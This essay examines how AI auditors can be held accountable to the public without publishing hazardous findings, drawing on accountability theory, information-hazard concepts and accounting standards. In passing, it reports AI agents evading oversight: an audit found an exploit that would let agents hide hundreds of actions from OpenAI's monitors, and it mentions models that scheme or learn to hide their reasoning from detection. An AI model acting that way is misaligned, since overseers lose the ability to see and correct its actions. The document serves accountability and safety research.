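# Holding AI auditors accountable to the public without spreading hazardous information

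## Who are the AI auditors, and to whom do they answer?

In an AI audit, an outside body uses information the public cannot see to examine an AI developer's practices or its safety and security claims. Audits matter most for frontier developers, the few companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta among them) that build the most capable general-purpose models. An auditor may read such a company's code and safety records, interview its staff and test models that nobody outside the company has used. It then reports its findings to the company and makes part of them public. Some of the withheld information could help someone build a weapon or bypass a safeguard, while some would only help a competitor. The public has to rely on the auditor's conclusions without seeing the evidence behind them, which leaves open the question of who checks the auditor.

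*Assessing AI* (Bogen, 2025), a survey for the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American advocacy group, found that people in the field often use "auditing", "evaluation", "assurance" and "red-teaming" (attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses) interchangeably. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) define an audit more strictly in *Frontier AI Auditing*. It involves verification, which means confirming a specific claim, such as how much computing power went into training a model, and evaluation, which means measuring what a system or an organisation is like. Both must rest on "deep, secure access to non-public information". By that standard, they wrote, frontier AI auditing did not yet exist at the end of 2025, though they counted a few recent reviews as early and limited examples. Organisations that mainly test models are usually called evaluators.

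A developer that tests its own systems has access to them but lacks independence. Its staff know the systems better than any outside auditor will, but the company wants to ship quickly, and its safety team can come under pressure to narrow a test or sign it off early. Brundage and colleagues cite the Boeing 737 MAX disasters as a warning against letting a manufacturer certify too much of its own work.

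Research on public models has the opposite problem, independence without access. An academic who tests a chatbot through the same interface as any customer has no obligations to the company. But she cannot test a version that the company uses only internally, or one with its safeguards switched off, and she cannot find out whether the company left an awkward result out of its own report. Audits are meant to combine independence with access, but they usually compromise on both. Bogen suggests judging independence by who controls which systems the assessor examines, which questions the assessor may ask, and how much of the findings the assessor can publish. By that test, an auditor whose client can edit the published findings is less independent than the academic, even if the auditor has seen much more.

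### Non-profits, companies and government institutes

METR is a non-profit that studies, among other things, whether AI systems could escape human control. In late 2025, METR (2025) set out a plan to assess that risk periodically for each company as a whole, where earlier work had concentrated on single models. It began a pilot in February 2026. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part and gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to the raw text those models produce while working through a problem. METR has since reviewed parts of Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report, the company's own assessment of the dangers its models pose.

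Apollo Research used to be a non-profit too. It specialises in scheming, in which AI systems covertly pursue aims their developers did not intend. In January 2026 Apollo Research (2026) announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social mission, because it doubted that a non-profit could meet the demand. It took money from investors and set up a team to sell safety products, starting with software that monitors AI agents. It continued to evaluate models for frontier developers, and said it wanted the software's first customers to be companies at the frontier of building or using agents. Brundage and colleagues worry about this kind of overlap and want a strict boundary between auditing a company and selling it other services. Apollo has some protections, including a separate product arm and board seats for directors who are independent of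 the company and its funders and may put the mission first. Law firms, accountants and penetration testers (specialists who break into computer systems with the owner's permission) could also supply audits, or parts of them.

Government institutes also audit AI, chiefly the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Both have tested models before release and found safety problems that the developers then fixed. Brundage and colleagues would still leave most auditing to private bodies under public supervision. They doubt governments can hire enough specialists or keep up with the technology, and they would rather not give one institution all the power over AI oversight.

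Whatever its legal form, a private auditor needs access that only the developer can give. At the end of 2025, developers took part voluntarily, and evaluators relied on their goodwill for this access and sometimes for funding. Brundage and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that even a limited audit costs $300,000 to $600,000, a significant sum for a small organisation.

### One audit from start to finish

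In the summer of 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, spent three weeks inside OpenAI to see whether they could defeat its monitoring system. The system is meant to catch misbehavior by the AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with some independence) that OpenAI uses for its own work.

An audit starts with an agreement on scope. Brundage and colleagues propose that a contract set the objectives and the auditor's responsibilities, but let the auditor adapt to unexpected findings. In practice, developers and evaluators have mostly negotiated each contract separately and kept its terms confidential. METR and Redwood assessed OpenAI's monitoring system as it existed on and before 21 July. The cut-off mattered because OpenAI was expanding the system while they tested it.

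The evaluators had unusually deep access. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, a Reuters story of 22 October 2026, reports that each group sent one researcher, who could read internal code and documents and talk to some of the technical staff. Both researchers worked on OpenAI's own devices, which never left the premises, and were escorted because companies fear that evaluators working on site will carry secrets to rivals. The exercise was a pilot of embedded evaluation, in which outside staff work inside the developer with access close to that of employees. Apollo Research argues that this level of access is necessary, since tests of the finished model could not have caught recent incidents that arose much earlier in development.

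The testing ran until 11 August and revealed several new vulnerabilities, including an exploit that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors.

After testing, the auditor drafts its findings and the company can respond. Under the procedure that Brundage and colleagues recommend, the company may correct factual errors, supply missing context and answer preliminary conclusions. Because this stage also gives the company an obvious chance to pressure the auditor, they want a record of the company's objections. Where appropriate, the final audit record would include it, so that readers can see what the company disputed and how the auditor dealt with it.

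Under the proposed scheme, the full report goes to the company's board and senior executives, and in some cases to a regulator. Outsiders get either a version with sensitive material redacted or a summary, and if the company writes the summary, the auditor attests that it is fair. OpenAI received a full report of 61 pages, while the public received a broad summary, and OpenAI had the right to redact sensitive information. METR and Redwood could not independently disclose those redactions, though they said they expected more transparency in future. METR had obtained better terms in the spring, when its risk report opened with a statement that, except where noted, the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions.

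OpenAI told the two groups that it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards. The Straits Times adds that the groups had not verified the fixes.

### The auditor as the one who must explain

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, Mark Bovens's 2007 article about the European Union, defines accountability narrowly as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a minister, journalist, court or parliament. The actor is obliged to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. All of these elements are required. Some scholars would drop the consequences, but Bovens keeps them because without the possibility of a sanction an actor is merely handing over information. The sanction need not be formal, and the forum need not impose it. For example, an ombudsman can expose a failing agency and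 leave parliament to act. *Can AI be Accountable?* (Kun, 2025) applies the same definition to AI and also holds that there is no accountability without sanctions.

Bovens counts auditors among the forums, the bodies that ask the questions, and an AI auditor does have that role when it examines a developer. But it also has its own conduct to explain, including which questions it chose or dropped, what it accepted on the company's word, and what it agreed not to publish. When it answers for these decisions, the auditor is the actor, and the forum could be any of several bodies.

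The client comes closest to fully meeting the definition. It reads the whole report, can challenge the draft, knows its own systems well enough to recognise a bad argument, and can penalise the auditor. Brundage and colleagues point out that even when the fee does not depend on the result, an auditor may suspect that future work or continued access does. They cite the American energy company Enron and the German payments firm Wirecard as examples of what happens when auditors earn most of their revenue from a few large clients. Developers can still want rigorous audits. OpenAI said that the summer's findings had helped it strengthen its safeguards, and a company that uses its own agents has good reason to want to know when they can evade its monitors. But a client has much less reason to want everyone else to learn about a flaw.

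Directors on a client's board need to know what executives might prefer to play down, and they can ask why the auditor did not investigate further. But they still owe their loyalty to the company.

A regulator could in principle do everything on Bovens's list, if the law gives it the full report and some power over the auditor. A legislature can question auditors in public. Apollo's chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, testified in the US Senate in 2026 about misaligned AI and the declining power of the tools for detecting it. Under the narrow definition, that testimony counts as expert information rather than accountability. It would become accountability if senators questioned him about how Apollo had conducted a particular audit and poor answers could have consequences.

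Bovens argues that courts are the clearest forum because they apply detailed legal standards, but AI auditing has few such standards. Brundage and colleagues found no generally accepted criteria specific enough for judging a frontier AI system. The lawsuit they imagine is brought by a company over an honest finding that damaged its sales or share price. The threat of such a suit makes an auditor careful about criticizing a client, but does little to help a member of the public who suspects that the auditor said too little.

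These forums want different things, which Bovens calls the problem of many eyes. A client might condemn an auditor for disclosing a detail, while a legislature would condemn it for hiding the same detail. Bovens also describes a problem of many hands, where outsiders cannot work out who was responsible for what. This could easily happen in an audit by two organisations with specialist subcontractors. Brundage and colleagues propose that one lead auditor answer for the whole audit.

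### What the public lacks

Most people will only see an audit's public summary. Bovens calls accountability to citizens and interest groups "social accountability", but he doubts that much of it deserves the name, since the power to judge and to sanction is often missing. Secret evidence weakens each part of the accountability relationship.

The auditor may explain itself, as METR did with its redaction statement, but a private contract can limit how far the explanation goes. Readers can send in questions, but the auditor cannot answer properly if that would mean showing the evidence. Kun notes that writing on AI accountability tends to concentrate on requests for information and the replies, and often leaves out the debate that should follow. The public's ability to judge the audit suffers most, because an outsider can assess the stated method and notice a contradiction but cannot tell whether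 the conclusion follows from evidence she has never seen. A careful auditor and a careless one could publish the same statement. The public can impose consequences mainly by damaging the auditor's reputation, but only after somebody discovers that an audit was bad, and the people best placed to discover it are inside the company that commissioned it.

The more reassuring an audit's finding is, the more it may depend on evidence from inside the company. In June 2026, writing about one of OpenAI's models, METR (2026) warned that it might become more worried if future models showed far fewer bad tendencies, because those models could have learned to evade detection. Auditors need deep access to internal systems to rule that out, and ordinary testing before release does not provide it.

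Publishing everything would not be enough either. Bovens insists that transparency alone is not accountability, because someone with standing still has to scrutinise what is published. Much of this material also means little to non-specialists. Kun notes that disclosure for the sake of accountability can harm safety, privacy and intellectual property, among other things. Developers already withhold details of how their models might assist with chemical or biological weapons, and Brundage and colleagues observe that in biology even the test questions and answer keys may be unsafe to publish.

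The public has to trust the auditor's account because it cannot inspect the evidence, but publishing all the evidence could cause some of the harm the audit was meant to prevent. Commercial secrecy makes this worse, because a reader who finds a gap in a public summary cannot tell whether the missing material is instructions for defeating a safeguard, a trade secret, or a finding the company would rather not discuss.

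## Which audit findings are dangerous to publish?

An auditor who wants to publish as much as possible still has to sort the material first, because some reasons for withholding it are much better than others. The usual starting point is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition in *Information Hazards* (2011), which describes an information hazard as any risk that arises when true information spreads, or could spread, and harms people or enables someone to harm them.

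Bostrom's definition of an information hazard is very broad. It covers the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, but also a football score that spoils a recording of the match. It even covers embarrassing information, so a company that calls an unflattering audit finding an information hazard is using the term correctly. Bostrom listed the ways knowledge can hurt people without assessing how serious each one is or how it compares with the benefits of openness. Auditors have to consider both, so it makes sense for them to reserve "hazardous information" for true information whose spread would help someone cause serious harm or would weaken a safeguard.

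### What an audit turns up

The clearest case is material that would help someone misuse a model. To find out whether a model can help build a biological weapon, an evaluator has to ask it, and a good answer is dangerous no matter who asked. It could be used to harm anyone, and it stays dangerous for a very long time because human biology can't be updated the way software can. Cutting the laboratory details from a report may not be enough. Bostrom distinguishes data hazards, such as a pathogen's genome, from idea hazards, where the general approach is all that a capable person needs.

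Evaluators in this field already keep most of their material private. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026) publishes two of its 107 biosecurity tests for AI agents as examples. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), a risk assessment of a Meta model, divides its biological and chemical tests into public tests, private tests of dual-use capabilities (those with both peaceful and harmful uses) and private tests of high-risk capabilities.

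Describing a weakness in a safeguard clearly enough for an attacker to exploit it endangers the people the safeguard protects. If the company runs the model on its own servers, it can sharply reduce the danger by fixing the fault for every user at once. It can't do this for an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, because existing copies keep the flaw. The danger also depends on how detailed the report is. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) points out that a general account of how a company trains its models to behave will rarely expose a particular vulnerability. Details of an internal monitor, or of a classifier that flags dangerous requests, could expose one.

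Auditors may also learn how a company protects its model's weights, the numbers set during training. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the company's monitoring. A published description of security weaknesses goes out of date once the company fixes them, but a theft before then cannot be undone. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), which describes practices among the industry body's member developers, would give assessors only the minimum information necessary and singles out weights and training data for protection.

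Publishing test questions undermines later audits, even when the questions do no direct harm, as with ordinary programming questions. Developers train models on huge quantities of public text, and once that text includes a test, a high score may only mean that the model has seen the answers. This problem doesn't go away with time, so evaluators have to replace the test with a new one.

Audits also collect personal data, because auditors may read logs of users' conversations and interview staff. Publishing this data could expose a user's private life or get an employee fired for telling the auditor that managers had ignored a warning. An audit's conclusions rarely depend on names, so the auditor can usually remove them without weakening the report. Removing names isn't enough, though, when a team is so small that a job title identifies the person.

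Publishing a trade secret harms the company that owns it. A rival that learns how the company trains its models can catch up more cheaply, which Bostrom calls an intellectual property hazard. The secret loses its value as competitors find the same method or move on to a better one, which probably happens quickly in AI.

The remaining findings are only embarrassing, such as a safety team's failure to run a test it had promised. Publishing them hurts the company but usually benefits the public. The best argument for discretion is that people behave differently when they expect an audience. Bostrom cites a study of the US Federal Reserve's monetary policy committee, which found that members voiced less dissent after the committee began publishing detailed transcripts. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* similarly warns that pressure to disclose could discourage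 developers from looking too closely at their own practices. These concerns are a decent reason to withhold an engineer's candid email, but not the conclusion it supports.

### The Canadian guidance

In early 2026, governments had not settled what evaluators should share. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) coordinates an international network of government AI institutes from nine countries and the European Union. In February it listed this question as open in *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. The Canadian AI Safety Institute addressed it later that year in *What information should AI evaluators share?*, which the Canadian government department ISED published. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes the Canadian post as "a case for maximum transparency".

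The post recommends transparency by default. Evaluators should at least state what a test is for, how it works, which model and settings they used, how far readers can trust the results, and any conflicts of interest. The post also recommends withholding three kinds of material. The first is datasets with dangerous contents, such as questions and answers about making weapons. The second is insights from adversarial testing, because publishing everything about a successful attack would give the public instructions for repeating it. The third is part of any test that developers might train on. The institute thinks this may have to be a large part, since a developer can use the published questions to generate many more like them.

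An evaluator who withholds dangerous material should still describe it. For a dangerous dataset, the institute suggests explaining how the evaluators built and validated it, and sharing some metadata and possibly synthetic examples. How much detail to give depends on the audience. The public should get enough to understand the result with as little risk of misuse as possible. Trusted bodies, such as governments and independent oversight organisations, can get more under suitable controls. Developers may need the detailed findings, including any vulnerabilities, to fix the problems.

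The guidance is for evaluators, and its list of things to withhold is mostly about test design. The list doesn't cover the trade secrets, personal data and embarrassing facts that an auditor will find by reading a company's code and interviewing its staff. It isn't meant to be exhaustive, so a company could still ask an auditor to withhold more. But because the list doesn't mention commercial value, the company would have to explain why a secret should stay out of a report.

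Some developers' own policies leave a lot of room for judgement. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one company's promise to publish evaluation results while taking care to "minimize information hazards" and protect commercially sensitive information. The reviewers wanted redaction criteria set in advance, so that the company would have less discretion once it had seen the results.

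### Findings that don't sort neatly

Some trade secrets are also evidence of risk. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) notes that seeing the training data helps evaluators work out which dangerous capabilities a model may have learned, but that disclosing it carries intellectual property and security risks. For example, a company might claim to have filtered hazardous virology out of its training data, and an auditor might find that the filter missed a third of it. The public should know that the filter failed, and the auditor can report this without naming any of the data sources, whose mixture is a legitimate secret.

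Sometimes an auditor can't explain a problem without revealing hazardous information. If a new training method makes a model better at hiding its reasoning from monitors, for example, describing the problem may give away the method. The auditor could still publish that the company's monitoring has become less reliable, and give the method to a regulator. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) proposes a single four-level ladder of disclosure for both information hazards and commercial confidentiality. These two reasons for withholding information deserve different treatment, even if a single ladder is convenient, because a company that keeps a commercial secret protects itself from a loss while other people may bear the risk that the secret conceals.

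Facts that are harmless separately can become dangerous together. Suppose an auditor tests four companies' safeguards the same number of times each and publishes only the pooled failure rate, 20%. Three of the companies then announce their own rates of 5%, 10% and 15%. The four rates must add up to 80%, so anyone can work out the fourth company's unpublished rate, 50%. ISED tells evaluators to analyse what readers could infer from adversarial test results before sharing them. This is good advice, but an auditor can't fully follow it alone when the other information needed for an inference may come from another auditor or a client's press office.

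A bare score can add risk even though it contains no instructions. Bostrom also describes attention hazards, where merely pointing at something raises the risk, even if it was already public. A ranking of models by how readily they help with dangerous requests would narrow down an attacker's huge number of options. How much this helps him probably depends on what he could have found out for himself. Anyone can try a few forbidden requests on several chatbots and see which ones refuse. But someone with no training in biology can't tell whether an answer about a pathogen is correct, and he could use a score from expert graders to decide which model to believe.

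MLCommons, an AI benchmarking consortium, had to decide which results to publish in 2026 when it tested how well eight open-weight models resisted jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards. On average, the models gave unsafe answers to about 11% of the plain requests and about 19% of the jailbreak versions. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) published an overall grade for each model. They also published results for each of eleven kinds of harm, but only with all eight models pooled, and withheld the 88 figures that would have shown how each model did on each kind. Because they considered every disclosure irreversible, they judged each one by the worst realistic harm it could do.

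They intend to treat two of the most serious categories differently in future. For weapons that kill indiscriminately, they expect never to publish anything more detailed than the pooled result. For child sexual exploitation, they expect to publish figures for each model, because child-safety experts told them that organisations responding to it would find the figures valuable. Whether such figures are worth publishing can thus depend on whether defenders can use them. In this first release, they withheld the breakdown for every category anyway, because the measurements were too rough to carry a proper margin of error. This also avoided leaving one conspicuous blank in a table, which might have drawn attention to the value of the missing information, a risk Bostrom warns about when people try clumsily to hide something.

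*ABC-Bench* (2026), which tests the biological skills of AI agents, reports that models already match or exceed experts on certain tasks. It acknowledges that reporting this is an attention hazard, and it leaves out one prompt, on evading screening. It concludes that helping developers and policymakers test for these capabilities is worth the remaining risk.

### Who gains more from publication?

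The argument for publishing weaknesses comes largely from software security. Attackers will probably find a flaw anyway, and defenders can't fix what they haven't heard about. Security engineers distrust "security by obscurity", in which a system is safe only while its workings stay secret. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025) applies this lesson to AI. Many AI companies' terms of service forbid or discourage the work needed to find flaws, and some researchers have been told to redact parts of their findings. Software researchers ran into similar barriers early on, and those conflicts led to the disclosure procedures they use today.

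Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, replied that AI researchers had borrowed this conclusion without checking that it applied to their field. They wrote after a dispute over GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI released in stages because it feared people would use it to produce large amounts of fake news and fake reviews. Critics of the staged release pointed out that delays in software security are much shorter. Two master's students at Brown University rebuilt the model and published their version to show that withholding the original was futile.

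Shevlane and Dafoe would compare how much a publication helps attackers with how much it helps defenders. The benefit to attackers depends on whether they would have learned the same thing anyway and whether they can use it. Those who gain most are skilled enough to apply a discovery but couldn't have made it themselves. The benefit to defenders depends on the same two factors, and also on how many people will start working on a solution, whether an effective one exists, and how much it costs to spread.

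Software does very well on the last two points. Within weeks, a programmer can often write a patch that removes the flaw completely and reaches users automatically. Physical locks do badly because they are hard to replace. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key, and the only fully effective remedy was to replace the whole system. Nuclear engineering does worse still, because the design of a centrifuge doesn't help anyone build a better bunker. Shevlane and Dafoe argued that misuse of AI is hard to fix because it often exploits social habits. Criminals had already used a synthetic voice to impersonate a chief executive on the telephone, and no patch can stop people from trusting a familiar voice.

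They tentatively concluded that publication would make security worse in a significant fraction of AI cases, and more often than in computer security. But they deliberately considered only the effects on security, and noted that openness may also be necessary for holding AI labs accountable, which is much of the reason auditors publish.

Audit findings vary more than research papers do. A faulty safeguard on a model that a company runs itself looks quite like a software flaw, because one organisation can fix it for everyone. Evidence that a model can help design a pathogen looks more like the nuclear case. I expect the benefits of publishing to outweigh the risks much more often for the faulty safeguard, once the company has repaired it.

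Later work gives reasons to treat even the faulty safeguard less like a software bug. *FLARE-AI* (2026), on reporting flaws in AI systems, observes that models are probabilistic and have no distinct exploited and non-exploited states. A fix may reduce a safeguard's failure rate from one in four to one in fifty, and somebody has to decide whether that is enough. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) adds that a failure in one model may transfer to others, so warning a single developer can leave the rest exposed. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) warns that there may be little anyone can do when a dangerous capability is found in a tool that is already public. These problems favour caution about the public version of a finding, but they also make it more important to tell other developers and auditors quickly.

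### One finding, four audiences

Tiered disclosure means giving different audiences different levels of detail about the same finding. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) supported sharing general insights with a broad audience and detailed scenarios with trusted technical bodies. In a hypothetical example, an auditor sends 200 dangerous requests of one kind to a model that a company runs on its own servers. The safeguard should block them all, but 46 get through, a failure rate of 23%.

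The developer needs the most detail, because it has to reproduce the fault and repair it. The auditor gives it a description of the general cause, the model version and settings, and half of the requests with the model's answers, but keeps the other half. Maple and colleagues recommend protecting test material from developers so that they can't just tune their systems to the known examples. After the repair, the auditor runs all 200 requests again. One gets through from the half that the developer saw, and 15 from the half that it didn't. The developer has taught its safeguard to recognise the examples, and most of the problem is still there. If the auditor had handed over all the requests, both of them might have believed the fault was fixed.

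The regulator has to decide whether the company can keep offering the model in the meantime. For that it needs the failure rate and its uncertainty (roughly 17% to 29%, if the requests were a fair sample), the severity of what got through, the versions affected, the company's timetable and the result of the second test. It doesn't need to keep the requests on file, where they could be stolen. Its own specialists can examine them under secure conditions if they want to check the finding.

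Other auditors receive the general cause of a weakness and enough information to test for it elsewhere, under a duty of confidentiality. They don't get the first company's code or anything else that would mainly interest a competitor, since some of them will be working for its rivals. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* suggests coordination centres that would send each organisation reports on the systems and harms it had signed up to hear about. Each new recipient could leak the information, so a weakness specific to one company's software should stay with that company and its regulator.

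The public learns that the safeguard failed against a broad category of dangerous requests, how serious the failure was, that the first repair didn't work, and what the auditor has withheld and why. It doesn't learn what the successful requests had in common. The auditor can delay publishing the exact failure rate until a repair has passed the second test, when the figure will be much less useful to an attacker but still useful to anyone judging the company. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that publishing the developer's planned follow-up actions could also increase accountability, because readers could later ask whether the developer had carried them out.

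Both the auditor and the company may be nervous about saying any of this before the repair is complete. The workshop participants worried that, without legal protection, people who know about an unmitigated risk will have strong reasons to conceal it. There is also an incentive to classify too much as dangerous. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026), a proposal for a leading machine-learning conference, would have a confidential panel check whether restricted evidence is sensitive enough to restrict. Claims that rest on evidence in the most restricted tier would also count for less, and authors couldn't use them to justify releasing a model. By that standard, the public would have little reason to accept the company's word alone if it later announced that its safeguard was now good enough.

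The plan changes if the model is open-weight. The company can publish a corrected version, but it can't make anyone install it, and an attacker will keep the old one, so waiting for a repair achieves much less. The auditor would probably have to keep the requests restricted indefinitely, while still telling the public about the broad failure so that people running the model could add their own protections or stop using it.

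## What must a public audit report say before readers can rely on it?

After an auditor has removed the dangerous material, most readers have only a few pages of conclusions to go on. Two auditors could both write that they found no evidence that a model can help with a new kind of cyberattack, even if one spent three weeks sending the model questions and the other spent a year reading the company's records. Readers need to know which of these the auditor did to judge how far they can rely on the conclusion.

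Brundage and colleagues propose standard contents for the full report. The auditor describes the risks it examined (the scope) and lists anything it left out, with the reason for each exclusion, such as a lack of resources or the company's refusal to give access. It then states how confident it is (its level of assurance), its overall conclusions and any reservations, the reasoning behind each conclusion, and its recommendations for fixing problems. Another auditor with the full report and the same access should be able to repeat the key steps and reach similar conclusions.

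The public would be guaranteed only a standardised summary of the scope, assurance level and conclusions. This would leave out the auditor's reasoning, which outsiders can criticise without seeing the evidence. Suppose an auditor concludes that a company can catch misbehaving AI agents because its monitor caught 95 of 100 attempts to evade it. If the company's own staff devised all 100 attempts, an outside researcher can see the weakness in that argument without reading any of the attempts. A public summary should therefore include at least an outline of the reasoning.

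A public audit report should also mention serious problems that the company fixed during the audit. Brundage and colleagues expect companies to have a chance to fix problems before publication, so a favourable report can mean that the auditor found nothing wrong or that it found something alarming and checked the fix. The system may be equally safe either way, but the second case reveals more about how the company works.

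Government guidance covers only part of what an audit report must say. In the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice*, government AI institutes tell outside evaluators to define exactly what they are measuring and to acknowledge what they have excluded. But the document deals only with automated tests and doesn't address how to interpret the results.

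### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels. At higher levels, the auditor relies less on the company's claims and is more likely to catch deliberate deception.

| Level | Typical length and access | What the auditor can catch | What the auditor can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | Weeks to a few months; tests through an interface, some internal documents and interviews | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documentation | Abilities that take skill to bring out; gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
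| 2: moderate | Months; internal records, samples of training logs, interviews across the company | Sloppy practice; cherry-picked test results; basic security failures | Problems outside the sampled areas; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| 3: high | Several years; full access to models and decisions, continuous monitoring | Most concealment; large hidden training runs | Extremely sophisticated deception, such as collusion or compromised hardware |
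| 4: very high | Continuous; tamper-evident records, surprise inspections, several audit teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Completely new ways of evading detection |

A reader can conclude from a favourable first-level report that an outsider looked at one system for a short time and found no glaring problems. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that some other fields wouldn't count such a review as an audit. They also warn that its conclusions go out of date quickly and reveal little about the company as a whole.

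At the second level, the auditor relies mainly on evidence it has gathered itself. It might rerun some of the company's tests and confirm that the company followed its own procedure for releasing a model. The reader can then conclude that the company did what it claimed in the areas the auditor sampled, as long as the company wasn't actively deceiving the auditor.

A third-level conclusion covers the whole company and is very likely to be true. But when the stakes are very high, a reader who expects the company to cheat whenever it can would not rely on that conclusion. The fourth level is for that reader, such as a government checking that a rival country's AI companies are complying with a treaty.

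In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought the best current audits reached the first level, and they recommended the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They thought the top two levels weren't yet feasible. They guessed that a second-level audit might cost $1 million or more, and that the higher levels might cost several million dollars a year.

Real audits may not fit into one level. The summer's audit of OpenAI's monitoring system involved much deeper access than Level 1 requires, but it was short and covered only one part of the company's defences. The level alone would misdescribe that audit, so a report should also state how long the audit lasted and what access the auditors had.

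The levels also measure the auditor's confidence, which readers can easily mistake for the company's safety. An auditor could be highly confident that a company's safeguards are terrible. If a company advertised its "Level 3 audit" without the conclusion, customers would learn how thorough the audit was but not what it found.

### Verdicts from accounting

Financial auditors also have to turn a lot of confidential work into a short public verdict. In the United States, auditors of listed companies follow the standards of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). Under *AS 3101*, they can give an unqualified opinion, the ordinary clean verdict, if they have followed those standards and conclude that the accounts as a whole are fairly presented "in all material respects". *AS 3105* sets out three alternatives: a qualified opinion, an adverse opinion and a disclaimer of opinion.

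Suppose an AI company claims that its monitor flags at least 90% of its agents' attempts to hide what they are doing. In an unqualified opinion, the auditor would agree that the claim is accurate in every respect that matters. In a qualified opinion, the auditor would agree except for, say, agents that handle customers' data, where the monitor flagged only 60% of attempts. In an adverse opinion, the auditor would reject the claim because the monitor flags only about half of all attempts. In a disclaimer, the auditor would give no opinion, perhaps because the company refused to hand over the monitor's logs.

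When a client's restrictions significantly limit an audit, the auditor should ordinarily disclaim an opinion and explain why in its own report. This rule is especially useful for AI. Without it, a company could get a better verdict by keeping the auditor away from the worst evidence.

The PCAOB also has strict rules about wording. A qualified opinion must contain the word "except" or "exception", because "subject to" isn't forceful enough. If the auditor's work was limited, the exception must concern the errors that the missing evidence might have revealed, not the limit itself. An AI auditor who wrote "except for limited access to logs" would make a company's refusal sound like a paperwork problem. Writing "except for any failures recorded in the logs that the company withheld" would show readers what the audit could have missed.

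Accountants distinguish between restricting an auditor's work and giving the auditor a narrow assignment. An auditor hired to report only on a company's balance sheet has a narrow assignment, but its work is unrestricted if it has full access to the records behind the balance sheet. AI auditors need the same distinction, but a company could exploit it by excluding awkward subjects before signing the contract. A public report should therefore list the important subjects that the auditor asked to examine and the company declined to include.

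Accounting also has two levels of assurance, reasonable and limited. Audits of American listed companies' accounts must provide reasonable assurance, which takes more work and lets the auditor state positively that the accounts are fair. According to the AUASB's *Application and Other Explanatory Material*, part of an Australian assurance standard, the procedures for limited assurance differ in nature and timing and are less extensive. The auditor then reports only that nothing has come to its attention to suggest a material misstatement. AI evaluators who write that they "found no evidence" of a dangerous ability make the same kind of statement, and its value depends on how thoroughly they searched.

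AI auditors don't yet have agreed criteria comparable to the detailed rules for financial accounts, so this part of the accounting model doesn't transfer well. An auditor can still give a clear verdict on a precise claim, such as the 90% figure, so the public summary should quote the claim. If the company has promised only to take safety seriously, the auditor has to choose its own criteria and publish them with the verdict.

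### How suppressed findings change a clean report

Even a carefully worded verdict can mislead readers if companies can choose which verdicts the public sees. As a hypothetical example, suppose that auditors examine 1,000 AI systems, 200 of which have a serious deficiency. The auditors find 80% of the real deficiencies and wrongly report a deficiency in 5% of the sound systems. They write 160 correct adverse reports and 40 mistaken ones. The other 800 systems get clean reports, but 40 of those systems have a deficiency that the auditors missed.

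If the auditors publish everything, the chance of a serious deficiency falls from 20% to 5% after a clean report (40 out of 800) and rises to 80% after an adverse one (160 out of 200).

If companies get half of the adverse findings removed, and those reports then read as clean, there will be 100 more clean reports, 80 of them about systems with real deficiencies. The chance that a system with a clean report has a deficiency rises to 13.3% (120 out of 900), more than two and a half times what it was before, even though the auditors have done the same work. If companies got every adverse finding removed, all 1,000 reports would look clean and the chance would be 20%, the same as without a report, so the public would learn nothing from reading one.

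Companies might instead withdraw half of the adverse reports, perhaps by using a silent exit, the right to leave an assessment without the public learning that it took place. The published clean reports would stay as reliable as before, but 100 systems would have no report, and 80 of them would have real deficiencies. Readers who knew that those audits had begun should infer an 80% chance of a deficiency from a missing report, the same as from a published adverse one.

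Other readers couldn't distinguish those 100 systems from ones that nobody had audited. If 9,000 other systems had never been audited, again with deficiencies in 20%, the chance of a deficiency in a system without a report would be 20.7% (1,880 out of 9,100). That is so close to 20% that readers would have almost no sign that any audits had been withdrawn.

### Announcements, refusals, redactions and expiry

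The simplest remedy is to announce every audit when it begins, with its subject and the date when the report is due. This works only if readers notice when a report fails to appear, and many may not. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) describes a simple game in which some players could disclose or withhold private information. They tended to disclose good news and withhold bad news, and many of the other players weren't suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback. Audits of frontier developers are rare, so the public gets little practice at interpreting a missing report. The auditor, or whoever keeps the list of announced audits, should therefore publish a notice when a report is overdue.

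The notice also needs to give the reason the audit stopped, because some audits stop for innocent reasons, such as a lack of staff. Suppose 100 audits that would have ended in clean reports also stopped early. Five of those systems would have a deficiency, so the chance that a system with a missing report has a deficiency would fall from 80% to 42.5% (85 out of 200). This helps a company with something to hide, because readers can't tell why its audit stopped.

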